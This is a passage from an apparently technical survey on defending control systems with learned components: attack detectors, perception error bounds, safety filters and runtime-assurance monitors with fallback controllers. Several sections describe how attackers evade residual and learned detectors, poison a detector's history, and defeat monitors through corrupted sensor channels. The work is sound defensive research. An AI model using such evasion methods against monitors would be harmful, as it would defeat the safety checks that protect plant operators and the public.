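The original vehicle, with its factor of 1.1, has no such limit. The growing error described earlier eventually takes it out of its lane at any threshold, so the assessor should report how long that takes. An attacker who speeds this up by holding the Kalman residual just under three standard deviations needs about 0.7 seconds.

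Urbina and colleagues compared detectors on testbeds, in simulations and on data from a working industrial network. Tests that accumulate evidence limited the damage better than the single-reading tests used in most earlier research. Models that included the control commands did better than models that predicted each reading only from past readings. A controller with integral action, which responds to the accumulated error, could also limit undetected attacks on actuators.

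Such calculations usually assume that the attacker avoids every alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls this a zero-alarm attack and distinguishes it from a hidden attack, which sets off the alarm at its normal false-alarm rate. A designer should also monitor for too few alarms, because a long period without any is unusual in normal operation. If the lane vehicle's alarm normally sounds on one step in 370, the chance of ten minutes without an alarm is about one in ten million.

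### Learned detectors as targets

The table's calculation worked because the residual is in metres and the plant's equations convert it into an offset. A learned detector instead scores how unusual the data are compared with its training examples. An attacker can search for inputs that get an ordinary score but lead to a harmful action, and no equation converts the score into a limit on the harm.

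Small changes to its inputs can make a learned detector miss attacks it would otherwise catch. In an early experiment, Jadidi, Pal and colleagues (2022, *Security of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems*) trained a neural network to recognise attacks in industrial sensor records. It caught all 5,243 attack records in the test set. They then shifted every input slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. At a strength of 0.4 the network caught 806 of the attack records, and at 0.6 it caught none. They report that retraining on altered records improved robustness by 92.8 per cent. But the altered inputs included dates and times, which a real attacker might not be able to change freely, and resisting this one-step method is weak evidence that the network would resist an attacker who tries again.

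*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a system against attackers who try again. The system protects a language-model agent that orders engine maintenance. A neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts how many more cycles an engine can run, up to 125. The attacker makes small changes to the sensor data so that a healthy engine seems about to fail.

The physics-based test uses the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises and falls by at most one cycle per cycle. It takes the last 30 predictions it accepted for that engine, carries each forward to the present, and uses their median as a reference. If the new prediction f lies too far below the lower reference A↓ or above the upper reference A↑, the system refers the decision to a person. The score is

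s = max(0 − (f − q), A↓ − f, f − A↑, 0)

where q = 27.9 cycles is the margin of error of the prediction. The first term checks that the pessimistic end of the prediction is not too far below zero.

They compared it with three alternatives. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a window of sensor data lies from the average of normal windows, scaled by their covariance. Adversarial training trains the prediction network on attacked examples to make it more resistant to attack. The width-based conformal test raises an alarm when several copies of the network disagree too much. The last two columns of the table give the share of healthy windows (more than 60 cycles left) on which the attack led to an order for immediate maintenance.

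| Defence | Clean windows flagged | Fixed attack | Re-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Width-based conformal test | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics-based test | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector was perfect against the fixed attack, but an attacker who optimised the changes to stay under its threshold could evade it on every window the team tried, typically shifting the prediction by 54 cycles. The weakness comes from applying the detector's formula to raw sensor data, where a small distance can go with a large change in the prediction. The formula itself is not at fault, since the chi-squared test uses the same one.

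A change that evades the physics-based test can shift the prediction by at most m + τ, where m is the distance from the honest prediction to the nearest limit and τ is the threshold. The proof of this bound assumes that the attacker cannot alter the prediction network, the calibration data, the thresholds or the test's code, and that the accepted predictions in the test's history are genuine. A separate guarantee on the false-alarm rate applies to the average engine, not to each one. For a target rate of 5 per cent, it needs complete records of at least 19 clean engines that resemble those in service.

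The 4.6 per cent applies only to an attacker who gets one attempt against a clean history. An attacker who keeps attacking can lower the prediction a little each time, and the false values then become the test's reference. This persistent attacker succeeded on 63.8 per cent of healthy windows, a higher rate than the re-optimised attack achieved against the Mahalanobis detector. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the persistent attacker is idealised and can choose any prediction within reach, but the large advantage in the table applies only to single attacks. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the persistent attacker's success to 48.0 per cent, while an interval of 50 cycles gave a slightly worse result than the original 63.8 per cent.

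An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. Changes designed to do this sent 96.1 per cent of decisions to a human, so the agent could do almost no work. Arunkumar and colleagues have no defence against this attack, although a sudden rise in alarms across many engines would reveal it.

### Conservation laws and conformal thresholds

Few physical quantities have a rule as simple as an ageing engine's. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues used a conservation law instead: pedestrians do not appear or vanish at a street junction, except through places such as building entrances and stations. Their model estimates the flow along every street in central Melbourne, although counters cover only 1.18 per cent of the street segments. Its score is

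z = (squared prediction error at the counters) + λ × (squared violation of the conservation law)

with an adaptive conformal threshold. The model learns the entrances' contribution from data, within limits, because an unlimited contribution could explain away any violation.

They measured how much the conservation law helped, using an approach similar to that of Urbina and colleagues. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector searched for the largest undetected distortion of the estimated flows, first without the conservation term (λ = 0) and then with it. With one falsified counter, the term cut the distortion from 9.4 to 4.3 per cent of all pedestrian traffic, a reduction of 54 per cent. With a third of the counters falsified, the reduction was 19 per cent, because the attacker could invent flows that nearly obeyed the law. These figures come from one search method, and a better attacker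 might find larger distortions.

The law has to describe the real streets. With five falsified counters, the reduction was 39 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent when the team replaced the street map with a network linking nearby places. That version still detected simple attacks well, so anyone checking only detection scores would have missed the loss. Slow attacks were hard for every method to detect. When a false count grew over 30 days, the best detector took a median of 79 hours to raise an alarm and missed 26 per cent of the attacks for at least a week.

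### Secret signals and changing systems

A detector can also test the plant actively. In watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks that the measurements respond to it. This can reveal a replayed recording, which contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* credits the idea to Mo and Sinopoli, who proposed it after showing that replayed recordings can defeat residual tests.

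The signal disturbs the plant. Suppose the lane vehicle's controller adds random steering corrections with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which raises the normal jitter from 7 to 9 cm. If an attacker replays an old recording, it will lack the response to these corrections, and a test for that response takes about two seconds to accumulate three standard deviations of evidence that it is missing. The vehicle is now steering by the recording and typically leaves its lane in about the same time. Doubling the corrections to 10 cm shortens detection to 0.8 seconds but raises the jitter to 14 cm.

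Watermarking would not expose the growing error, however strong the watermark, because that attack shifts live pictures, which still show the vehicle responding to every correction. Watermarking also doesn't work for a sensor like a pedestrian counter, because the operator cannot influence what it measures.

Moving target defence changes part of the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) randomises the alarm threshold. The threshold is high in some periods to keep false alarms rare, and low in others to limit what a hidden attacker can do. Randomising it causes extra false alarms but does not disturb the plant.

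Changing network addresses is riskier, because a command that arrives late or gets lost can upset the process. *BALLAST* uses a learned model of the plant to predict the physical effect of each change and blocks those that would take the plant outside its limits. On a water-treatment testbed, it cut the success of an attacker's network scans by 85 per cent. The plant never left its limits in 50 runs, compared with five violations for a similar scheme without the check. With only 50 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The learned model also needs protection, and a separate check based on the balance of water entering and leaving the tanks guards against poisoned training data.

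### Two residuals in one framework

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, bring many of these methods into a single theory. It uses the familiar residual for measurements and adds an input residual, which is the difference between a command and what the control law should have produced:

r_u = u − Fx̂

where F is the controller's gain. Li and colleagues found that detectors using the input residual can be better at finding attacks. Their explanation is that attacks and faults affect different parts of the combined space of commands and measurements, which makes it possible to tell them apart. The theory also covers watermarking and moving target defence.

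In the lane vehicle, the control law is u = −0.6y, so u + 0.6y should always be zero. Suppose a small device beside the camera network receives the network's genuine report and the steering command that comes back. If an attacker subtracts 1 cm from the report on its way to the controller, the device finds a difference of 0.6 cm. Noise does not hide this difference, because the same noisy reading is in both terms. The device would catch the growing error on its first step. It would miss a false picture that entered before the camera network, because the command would still match the report.

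The theory assumes that the plant and controller are linear and unchanging, and that the designer knows the plant's matrices. A linear gain computed from data can meet the condition on the controller, though the designer still needs a model of the plant. A neural-network policy does not meet that condition. A designer could still run a second copy of the policy beside the sensors and compare its commands with those that arrive, which would reveal tampering in transit. But the proofs that separate attacks from faults would not apply, and if the policy had a backdoor, both copies would give the same harmful command.

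### Whether detection can be enough

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that security centred on detection is "fundamentally insufficient" for physical systems that contain AI. One reason is that detection can be too slow. A protective relay in a power grid works on a 4-millisecond cycle, while one method of exposing fake audio and video needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal to find the trace of the mains frequency. Sensor noise can hide an attack, and false alarms that interrupt a physical process are expensive. Generative models can also produce false sensor data that are consistent with the physics, and detectors trained on one generation of fakes do worse on the next. The survey recommends verifying where data came from, checking them against physics, and using several layers of defence. It advises against letting a detector alone decide what a safety-critical system does.

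The best reply, based on Urbina and colleagues' measure, is that a detector can protect a plant without catching the attacker, if an attacker who stays hidden can do little harm. For example, an attacker can evade the Kalman residual alarm on the stable lane vehicle indefinitely, but cannot hold the vehicle outside its lane. The survey's examples are mostly detectors of fake media, which give no such limit on the harm a hidden attacker can do.

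The reply works only if the plant limits the damage and the designer has a model for calculating that damage. The original lane vehicle doesn't meet the first condition, and a system whose only evidence is a neural network's output doesn't meet the second. The survey is right about these systems, and their designers need protection that does not depend on an alarm.

### Signs of a badly chosen detector

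An assessor can often recognise a poor choice from the documentation:

- Nobody can translate the threshold into a physical quantity, such as metres off centre or degrees too hot. The designer then cannot know what an undetected attack could do.
- The tests use only attacks that someone designed before the detector existed. On such tests the Mahalanobis detector looked better than the physics-based one.
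- The score gives credit for a whole attack if the detector flags any moment of it. Researchers call this point adjustment. On Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues' hardest attack, it put every detector between 0.91 and 0.96, while a stricter score ranged from 0.11 to 0.57.
- The false-alarm count leaves out equipment faults. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports no false alarms during normal operation of a water-treatment testbed. But a valve there sometimes opened slowly, which could trigger the alarm, and the researchers did not count this as false because their detector cannot tell a fault from an attack. An operator who has to respond each time might count differently.
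- The average detection delay is longer than the plant takes to leave its safe set, or the report gives no delay at all.
- The detector reads only the signals that the controller uses, as the lane vehicle's does.

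## Designing the loop to tolerate a learned component's errors

If designers know how large a learned component's errors can be, they can make the rest of the control loop safe for every error up to that size, so the loop needs no alarm to detect them. Control engineers call this robust design and have long used it to handle wind, friction and imprecise gauges. With a learned component, the hard part is finding an error limit that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

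### How large an error the lane vehicle can tolerate

If the camera network's error never exceeds g metres and all other noise is ignored, the offset halves at each step and the error then moves the vehicle by at most 0.6g. The offset therefore settles within 0.6g / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2g, whatever pattern the errors follow. A steady bias of g produces this maximum offset, so an attacker cannot push the vehicle further off by varying the error from step to step. The 0.83 m limit found earlier for a steady bias also holds for errors that vary.

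Disturbances reduce the error the loop can tolerate. If wind and ruts can push the vehicle by up to W metres a step, the offset can reach 1.2g + 2W. A normal distribution has no largest value, so the designer has to choose W. Setting it at three standard deviations gives W = 0.06 m, which lowers the tolerable error to 0.73 m. On an exposed road where gusts can push the vehicle 0.2 m a step, the tolerable error would be 0.5 m.

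The steering gain also matters:

| Steering gain | Everyday jitter (standard deviation) | Largest offset | Tolerable error when W = 0.06 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.0 cm | 1.5g + 5W | 0.47 m |
| 0.6 | 7.3 cm | 1.2g + 2W | 0.73 m |
| 1.1 | 11.2 cm | 1.1g + W | 0.85 m |

No controller can get the first term below 1.1g. If the camera may be wrong by g metres, a vehicle g metres to the left of the centre and one g metres to the right can produce the same reading, so the controller has to give both the same command. One step later they are 2.2g apart, so at least one of them is 1.1g or more from the centre.

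The gain that tolerates the largest errors gives the roughest ride in normal conditions. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that a similar conflict applies to learned perception in general. Algorithms that use the training data to maximize accuracy tend to perform poorly when the sensor's errors change, while more varied training data makes them robust but less accurate in normal conditions.

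The same calculation covers some learned controllers. If a network replaces the steering rule and its command never differs from −0.6y by more than c metres, c adds to W. Schoellig and colleagues list networks trained to imitate a predictive controller as a case where such a margin can keep the plant within its constraints. A policy trained by trial and error has no reference rule from which to measure c.

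### Error limits that hold near the training data

Engineers can measure a network's error only where they have taken pictures, and the vehicle may go elsewhere. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) therefore requires the loop to stay inside the region where the error limit holds. Suppose the test drives covered offsets up to 0.5 m, and the error there never exceeded 0.3 m. A vehicle that starts near the centre then stays within 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.48 m, so it never leaves the tested region. If the largest error had been 0.35 m, the vehicle could reach 0.54 m, where engineers have not measured the network's error.

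*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) assumes an error bound that grows with distance from the training data. The bound is R + Sd, where R is the largest error on the training pictures, d is the distance from the nearest training state, and S is a slope. Suppose the lane vehicle's network learned from pictures taken on the centre line, with R = 0.1 m and S = 0.5. The error is then at most 0.1 m plus half the offset, and the offset is at most 1.2 times the error plus 0.12 m. Together, these two bounds limit the offset to 0.6 m and the error to 0.4 m.

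With S = 0.7, the same calculation allows an offset of 1.5 m, which is outside the lane. At S = 0.83 or above, it gives no limit, because each extra centimetre of offset can cause enough extra error to push the vehicle another centimetre out. The theorem extends this to any known linear plant. It requires the loop's sensitivity to measurement error (1.2 here) multiplied by S to be below 1, with some room left for R and the disturbances. For one class of loops, they proved that the plant's stability actually depends on such a condition.

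The method requires a lot of data and reduces performance. To estimate S, engineers must sample densely around each training point, and a grid with ten divisions per dimension needs ten points for one state variable but 10,000 for four. A controller that responds less to measurement error also follows its course less closely. The team tested the method on a simple simulated vehicle with four state variables, steered using dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. One perception network needed about 30,000 training images. Across 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed near the training data, whereas standard designs drifted away from it until perception failed.

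*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, scales further by accepting a weaker limit. It fits a curve over the errors measured at different places, then plans the route and the controller together. In a simulated car park with part of the camera's view obscured, the car drove around the obscured area. It broke a constraint in 1.6 per cent of 750 runs, against 6.5 per cent for a planner that assumed perfect perception and 55.9 per cent for one that looked for good views but left no safety margin. Planning a 4.5-second manoeuvre took 3.6 seconds. The team also ran it on a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables, though without images, and on a real TurtleBot.

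The proof behind these results holds only if the curve lies above every error. A curve fitted to 50 measurements lay above the error in 91.4 per cent of 500 test states. With 500 measurements this rose to 99 per cent, and using 1,500 brought no improvement. If the curve lay above 99 per cent of errors, a lane-keeping vehicle that processes ten images a second would still meet an error above the curve about every ten seconds, and an attacker would search for such errors.

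### Perception contracts

A single error limit for the whole road is stricter than necessary in places where errors do no harm. A perception contract instead specifies which outputs are acceptable in each state of the plant. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) builds one by first proving the loop safe with perfect perception, then working out how much error the outputs can have before that proof fails.

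For the lane vehicle, with disturbances up to 6 cm, the next offset stays within 1 m if 1.1x − 0.6y lies between −0.94 and 0.94. In the middle of the lane, the vehicle can therefore tolerate a reading that is wrong by up to 1.57 m in either direction. At the edge, where x = 1, any reading from 0.27 m to 3.4 m is acceptable. The network can underestimate the offset there by up to 0.73 m but overestimate it by up to 2.4 m, since an overestimate only makes the vehicle steer back harder.

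*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) separates two conditions for using a contract, which defines the network's acceptable outputs. Correctness means that every acceptable output keeps the plant in the safe set. Engineers can prove this from the plant and controller alone, so the proof does not depend on the network's size. Conformance means that the real network's outputs always fall within the contract, and engineers have only test data to support this.

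The team also used contracts to correct perception while a car was driving. A controller does not know the car's true state, so they used the contract in reverse to find which states could have produced the network's output. The controller then acted as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. In practice, they trained a second network on 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs to produce the set of possible states.

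Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA with three road shapes, six kinds of weather (five of them deliberately bad) and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. They traced the 12 remaining failures to broken conformance, meaning that the car's true state was missing from the list. On test data, the list contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

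All three controllers used the same perception networks, but the correction rescued all 15 unsafe runs with the simplest steering rule, 12 of 15 with the second controller, and only 6 of 15 with the third. An assessor therefore needs to judge the perception network together with the controller that uses it.

### Lipschitz limits and formal verification

Test data alone cannot establish conformance, because the network might behave unexpectedly on inputs that fall between two test images. Engineers can bound the error everywhere between two nearby test points if they know the error at those points and the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

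In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry certified an error limit for a network that works out a camera's position from a picture of a flat object of known shape. They used the camera's geometry to calculate what the object looks like from every point on a fine grid of positions and angles, and ran the network on all of these pictures. The certified limit is the largest error on the grid plus a Lipschitz term to cover the gaps between grid points.

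| Object | Grid positions | Largest error on the grid | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.58 million | 375 mm | 434 mm |
| Model runway markings, seen from 1.2 to 4 m | 5.83 million | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm |

Most of each limit comes from the network's own worst error, and the gaps between grid points added little. That error is probably larger because the team had to hold the network's weights within a narrow range during training to keep its Lipschitz constant small. On pictures of the sign, the network's median error was 57 mm, against 5 mm for a standard geometric method. However, the geometric method gave a usable answer for only 82 per cent of the pictures, and its orientation error on those reached 82 degrees, compared with at most 12 degrees for the network.

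This guarantee holds when an attacker alters any pixels, in any pattern, up to a fixed budget, and the limit grows in proportion to that budget. It does not cover a large object in front of the sign or a general change in the lighting.

Formal verification uses a logic solver to try to prove that no input in a given range can make the network break a rule. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that these solvers work poorly on large networks and on inputs as large as a camera image. To work around this, researchers have trained a second network to generate the camera image for each state of the plant, then verified both networks together as one function with only a few inputs. The proof covers only the generated images, and a real camera may produce different ones. Leeman and colleagues chose their fitted curve because rigorous bounds from Lipschitz constants and verifiers are typically too conservative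 for planning. The runway figures support this, since a 2 m bound on position is of little use when the camera is at most 4 m away.

### Filters that correct unsafe commands

The methods above adjust the controller to suit the error. A designer who wants to keep a learned controller as it is can instead put a safety filter after it. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

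Most such filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The plant may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and can never cross. At each moment the filter takes the controller's desired command u_d and solves a small optimisation problem: find the u that minimises ‖u − u_d‖² while meeting this condition.

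Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted the filter to uncertain measurements. If the state estimate may be wrong by up to ε, they subtract a margin ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) from the left side of the condition, where c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the plant's behaviour changes with its state. The margin grows with the size of the command u because the effect of a larger command is less certain.

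A simple filter for the lane vehicle shows what this costs. Let it allow any command that is certain to leave the vehicle within 1 m at the next step, given disturbances up to 6 cm, and suppose the camera reports an offset of 0.5 m:

| Possible camera error | Steering corrections the filter allows |
|---|---|
| None | −1.49 m to 0.39 m |
| Up to 0.3 m | −1.16 m to 0.06 m |
| Up to 0.8 m | −0.61 m to −0.49 m |

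When the error can be as large as 0.8 m, the filter determines the steering almost entirely. At 0.85 m only one command is left, and beyond that there is none. The limit is the same as for the gain of 1.1, because two positions may produce the same reading and a filter cannot tell them apart.

The team calculated the largest tolerable error for each state, which engineers can also use to decide where to collect the most training pictures. They then simulated a Segway whose tilt was estimated by a model trained on 800 camera images. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which was set for errors up to 0.2, even though the error briefly reached 0.201. The evidence is limited to a few simulated runs. When no command satisfies the filter's condition, the practical version can relax that condition, which keeps the software running but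 gives up the strict guarantee.

Filters can also allow for errors in the model of the plant. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, flew a 38-gram quadrotor past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres a second. During the flight, a small network learned the wind's effect, updating twice a second, and a conformal method estimated how wrong the network might be. The filter used both the learned model and the error estimate, and ran 100 times a second. The method guarantees safety with a chosen probability, provided the plant and its motion are smooth. It learns from the drone's measured states, so false measurements would corrupt both the model and the estimate of its error.

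### When an attacker chooses the error

A limit measured on ordinary pictures does not cover an attacker who can replace them. The growing false offset described earlier starts at 1 cm and exceeds 0.73 m after 4.6 seconds. A stricter proof about the network would not prevent this, because the network reads the attacker's pictures correctly.

The designer can still limit the error from outside the learned component. Suppose the lane vehicle has a second position sensor that the attacker cannot reach, accurate only to within 0.3 m. The controller uses the camera's report if it is within 0.4 m of the second sensor's reading, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest value in that range. The position used for steering is then never wrong by more than 0.7 m, even if an attacker chose the picture, which is within the 0.73 m that the vehicle can tolerate. In normal driving, the vehicle still gets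 most of the benefit of the more accurate camera. The guarantee depends on the second sensor being trustworthy, which is easier to defend than a claim about every possible picture.

If an attacker can only change the scene, the designer can use the largest error found in tests as the error limit, but this has the same weakness as the earlier 0.3 m limit for paint and stickers.

### Robust training and unseen attacks

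Many designers try to make the control policy itself resistant to attack through adversarial training, but it is difficult to set the strength of the training attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors build up over a run, so a strong attack can make the task impossible even for the best policy, while the policy learns nothing useful from a weak one.

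The larger doubt is whether the resistance carries over to attacks that the policy was not trained against. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that it may not. The team trained a detector and a second, safer policy on attacks they had found against an existing controller. For a simulated humanoid, this defence stopped 91.9 per cent of those attacks, but a second search, against the defended controller, found only 22.9 per cent fewer unsafe states than the first. On several simpler plants the second search found no unsafe states, so the result depends heavily on the task.

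Recent results are similarly mixed. In tests on simulated driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) found that policies often did well against the attacks used in their own training but worse against others. The paper's own method, which keeps looking for rare and dangerous situations during training, held up better. *ASGARD* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results, for a defence that protects drones when an attacker alters their commands. The defence was trained only on attacks on pitch, then tested on attacks on roll, thrust and gain. Drones using it completed 77 per cent of their missions and crashed in 7 per cent, while those using a rival defence completed 49 per cent and crashed in 35 per cent. However, all four attacks tamper with commands, so this is evidence of transfer only between similar attacks, and a 7 per cent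 crash rate is still far from safe.

Published robustness scores may also be too optimistic, because an attack that is itself a trained policy works well only with the right settings. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier studies tried as few as 30, 50 or 216 attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 versions of one attack against each of five policies and found that settings that defeat one defence often fail against another. The policy with the best mean or median score failed catastrophically under some of the attacks. The paper recommends averaging over only the most damaging attacks, such as the worst 5 per cent (about 22 of the 432). This is a fairer way to choose between policies, but it does not provide the g required for the lane calculation, because an attacker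 can always train another version.

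## Handing over to a fallback controller and recovering

A designer cannot tell from test scores how bad a trained policy's next command could be. This matters less with runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a verified fallback controller before the plant becomes unsafe. The method works the same way whether the policy is badly trained, hacked or backdoored. Its weak point is the monitor, which relies on sensors to determine the plant's state, and an attacker may control those sensors.

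### How a handover works

Suppose a trained policy now steers the lane vehicle and can move it sideways by up to 10 cm a step. The fallback is a fixed steering rule that can move it by up to 14 cm, and wind and ruts can push it by up to 6 cm. The designer works out three sets of offsets:

| Set | Meaning | Largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The vehicle is in its lane | 1 m |
| Recoverable set | The fallback can still keep the vehicle in its lane | 0.8 m |
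| Trigger set | The policy may keep control | 0.58 m |

The recoverable set is smaller than the safe set because the fallback has limited steering. At 0.9 m the vehicle is still in its lane, but if the wind keeps pushing it outwards, its next offset is 1.1 × 0.9 + 0.06 − 0.14 = 0.91 m even with the fallback steering back as hard as it can, and it leaves the lane within eight steps. The trigger set is smaller still because the policy may give one more bad command before the monitor reacts. From 0.58 m, the worst command in the worst wind takes the vehicle to 0.8 m, where the fallback can just hold it.

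*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, by Yasser Al-Eryani, says that people often confuse the safe set with the recoverable set, which is an error because a monitor that waits until the state reaches the edge of the safe set acts too late. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control over the plant than the policy has, because otherwise the fallback could not undo what the policy did. If the lane vehicle's fallback could steer by only 10 cm, the recoverable set would shrink to 0.4 m.

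A fallback can be as simple as braking as hard as possible, as in the rover example in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the recoverable set contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the distance is 2 m. Before each command from the neural network reaches the wheels, the monitor predicts the state the rover would be in one step later, and switches to braking if that state is not recoverable.

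### From Simplex to neural controllers

Seto and colleagues described this design in 1998, under the name Simplex, as a safe way to upgrade control software while a plant was running. Engineers could try a new controller without first proving it correct, because the old one could take over. Aviation adopted the idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for aircraft as its running example of a Simplex design. The tutorial contrasts Simplex, which switches controllers, with the safety filters described earlier, which adjust each command. Runtime assurance in aircraft now has an industry standard, ASTM F3269, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) cites in describing how a safety filter was put on an F-16 jet.

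The same reasoning applies to neural networks that are too large to verify. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the runtime layer is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, rather than make it verifiable, so that the controller acts only while the conditions for safety hold. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, both of which can be small.

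Phan and colleagues' version also retrains the network after it causes a handover. But their proof assumes that the monitor has access to the plant's full state.

### How many corrupted sensors a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani examined the guarantee when an attacker can write anything to q of the monitor's measurement channels. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, no reaction delay, and a monitor that hands over only once the plant has left the trigger set. Such a monitor keeps the plant safe against every attack of this kind if and only if the safety-relevant output can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. This condition is sparse observability, applied only to the quantities that decide whether the plant is safe. A monitor may need to determine the vehicle's offset but not its fuel level.

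The factor of two comes from an attack that makes a safe trajectory and an unsafe one look the same. Suppose the lane vehicle has four position sensors and an attacker controls two of them. As the vehicle drifts out of its lane, two sensors report the drift, and the attacker makes the other two report normal driving near the centre. In a second case, the vehicle really is near the centre, and the attacker controls the opposite pair and makes them report the drift. All four readings are the same in both cases at every step. Handing over would interrupt the vehicle that is driving normally, and not handing over would let the other one leave its lane. A fifth sensor would let the monitor distinguish the two cases, because at least three of the five would then be correct.

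In a plant with many states, the attacker looks for a pattern of motion that shows up on no more than 2q channels. They push the plant along this pattern and cancel its effect on the q channels they control. The effect remains on the other q, but the same readings would also be consistent with an attack on those channels. If no such pattern affects safety, every explanation of the readings that involves at most q corrupted channels leads to the same conclusion about whether the plant is safe, and the monitor can act on it.

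Al-Eryani computed the limits for a simulated mobile network of six cells in a ring, where a learned controller moves traffic between cells. The monitor had eight channels: six based on reports from phones, which an attacker could falsify, and two counters inside the base station. The number of corrupted channels it could tolerate depended on what the operator counted as unsafe:

| Condition the monitor has to check | Tolerable corrupted channels |
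|---|---|
| No cell is overloaded | 1 |
| One particular cell is not overloaded | 2 |
| The total load is not too high | 3 |

Narrowing the condition does not always help. A condition on three of the six cells still allowed only one corrupted channel, and narrowing it gave no gain on networks laid out as a directed chain.

The third counter made a much larger difference, raising the limit to all six phone channels, because three counters determine the load in every cell without data from the phones. If the attacker might also reach the counters, the limit is two. The position of the counters also matters. Two counters in neighbouring cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring. A designer should calculate the best positions for each network instead of assuming that the sensors should be spread out.

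The calculation needs an accurate model, which is a problem for plants known only from data. When Al-Eryani fitted the network's model to 400 samples, the model was wrong by only 0.14 per cent, yet the test gave a limit of three corrupted channels when the true limit was one. Some dangerous patterns that are invisible on the true network's remaining channels are very faintly visible in the fitted model. A yes-or-no test counts them as visible, even though real noise would hide them.

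The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a margin γ, which measures how strongly the least visible dangerous deviation shows up after the worst 2q channels are removed. The learned controller can run without needless interruptions if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

Here v is a limit on the total noise in the monitor's measurements, τ is the trigger, and τ₀ is the largest deviation at which the operator wants the learned controller to keep running. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.2, so the monitor can tolerate total noise of up to about 0.046.

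### An attacker who controls the switch

If more channels are corrupt than the limit allows, a monitor can still keep the plant safe. It finds every state that could have produced the readings and hands over to the fallback controller if any of them lies outside the trigger set. With the four position sensors, it would hand over as soon as either pair reported a dangerous drift.

Al-Eryani tested several monitors on the ring network with two corrupted channels, one more than the network could tolerate. A load deviation of 1 means a cell is overloaded.

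| Monitor | Hands over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one possible state, chosen by the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Hands over if the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Assumes the worst possible state | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Assumes the worst, but uses an out-of-date estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The worst-case monitor kept the network safe and let the learned controller run for longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement did. But an attacker who pushes the plant to the trigger point can force a handover at any time, and no monitor that reads these channels can prevent it. The design turns a hidden safety failure into a visible loss of service, which is an improvement only if the fallback can take over safely at a moment the attacker chooses.

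The fallback also has to be strong enough to keep the system safe after the handover. Al-Eryani also simulated the truthful adversary, who creates real congestion with real phones. The monitor handed over correctly, and the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five.

These results come from a linear model of a small network. They also assume that the attacker controls the same channels throughout, although a real attacker might switch between them.

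### The time budget

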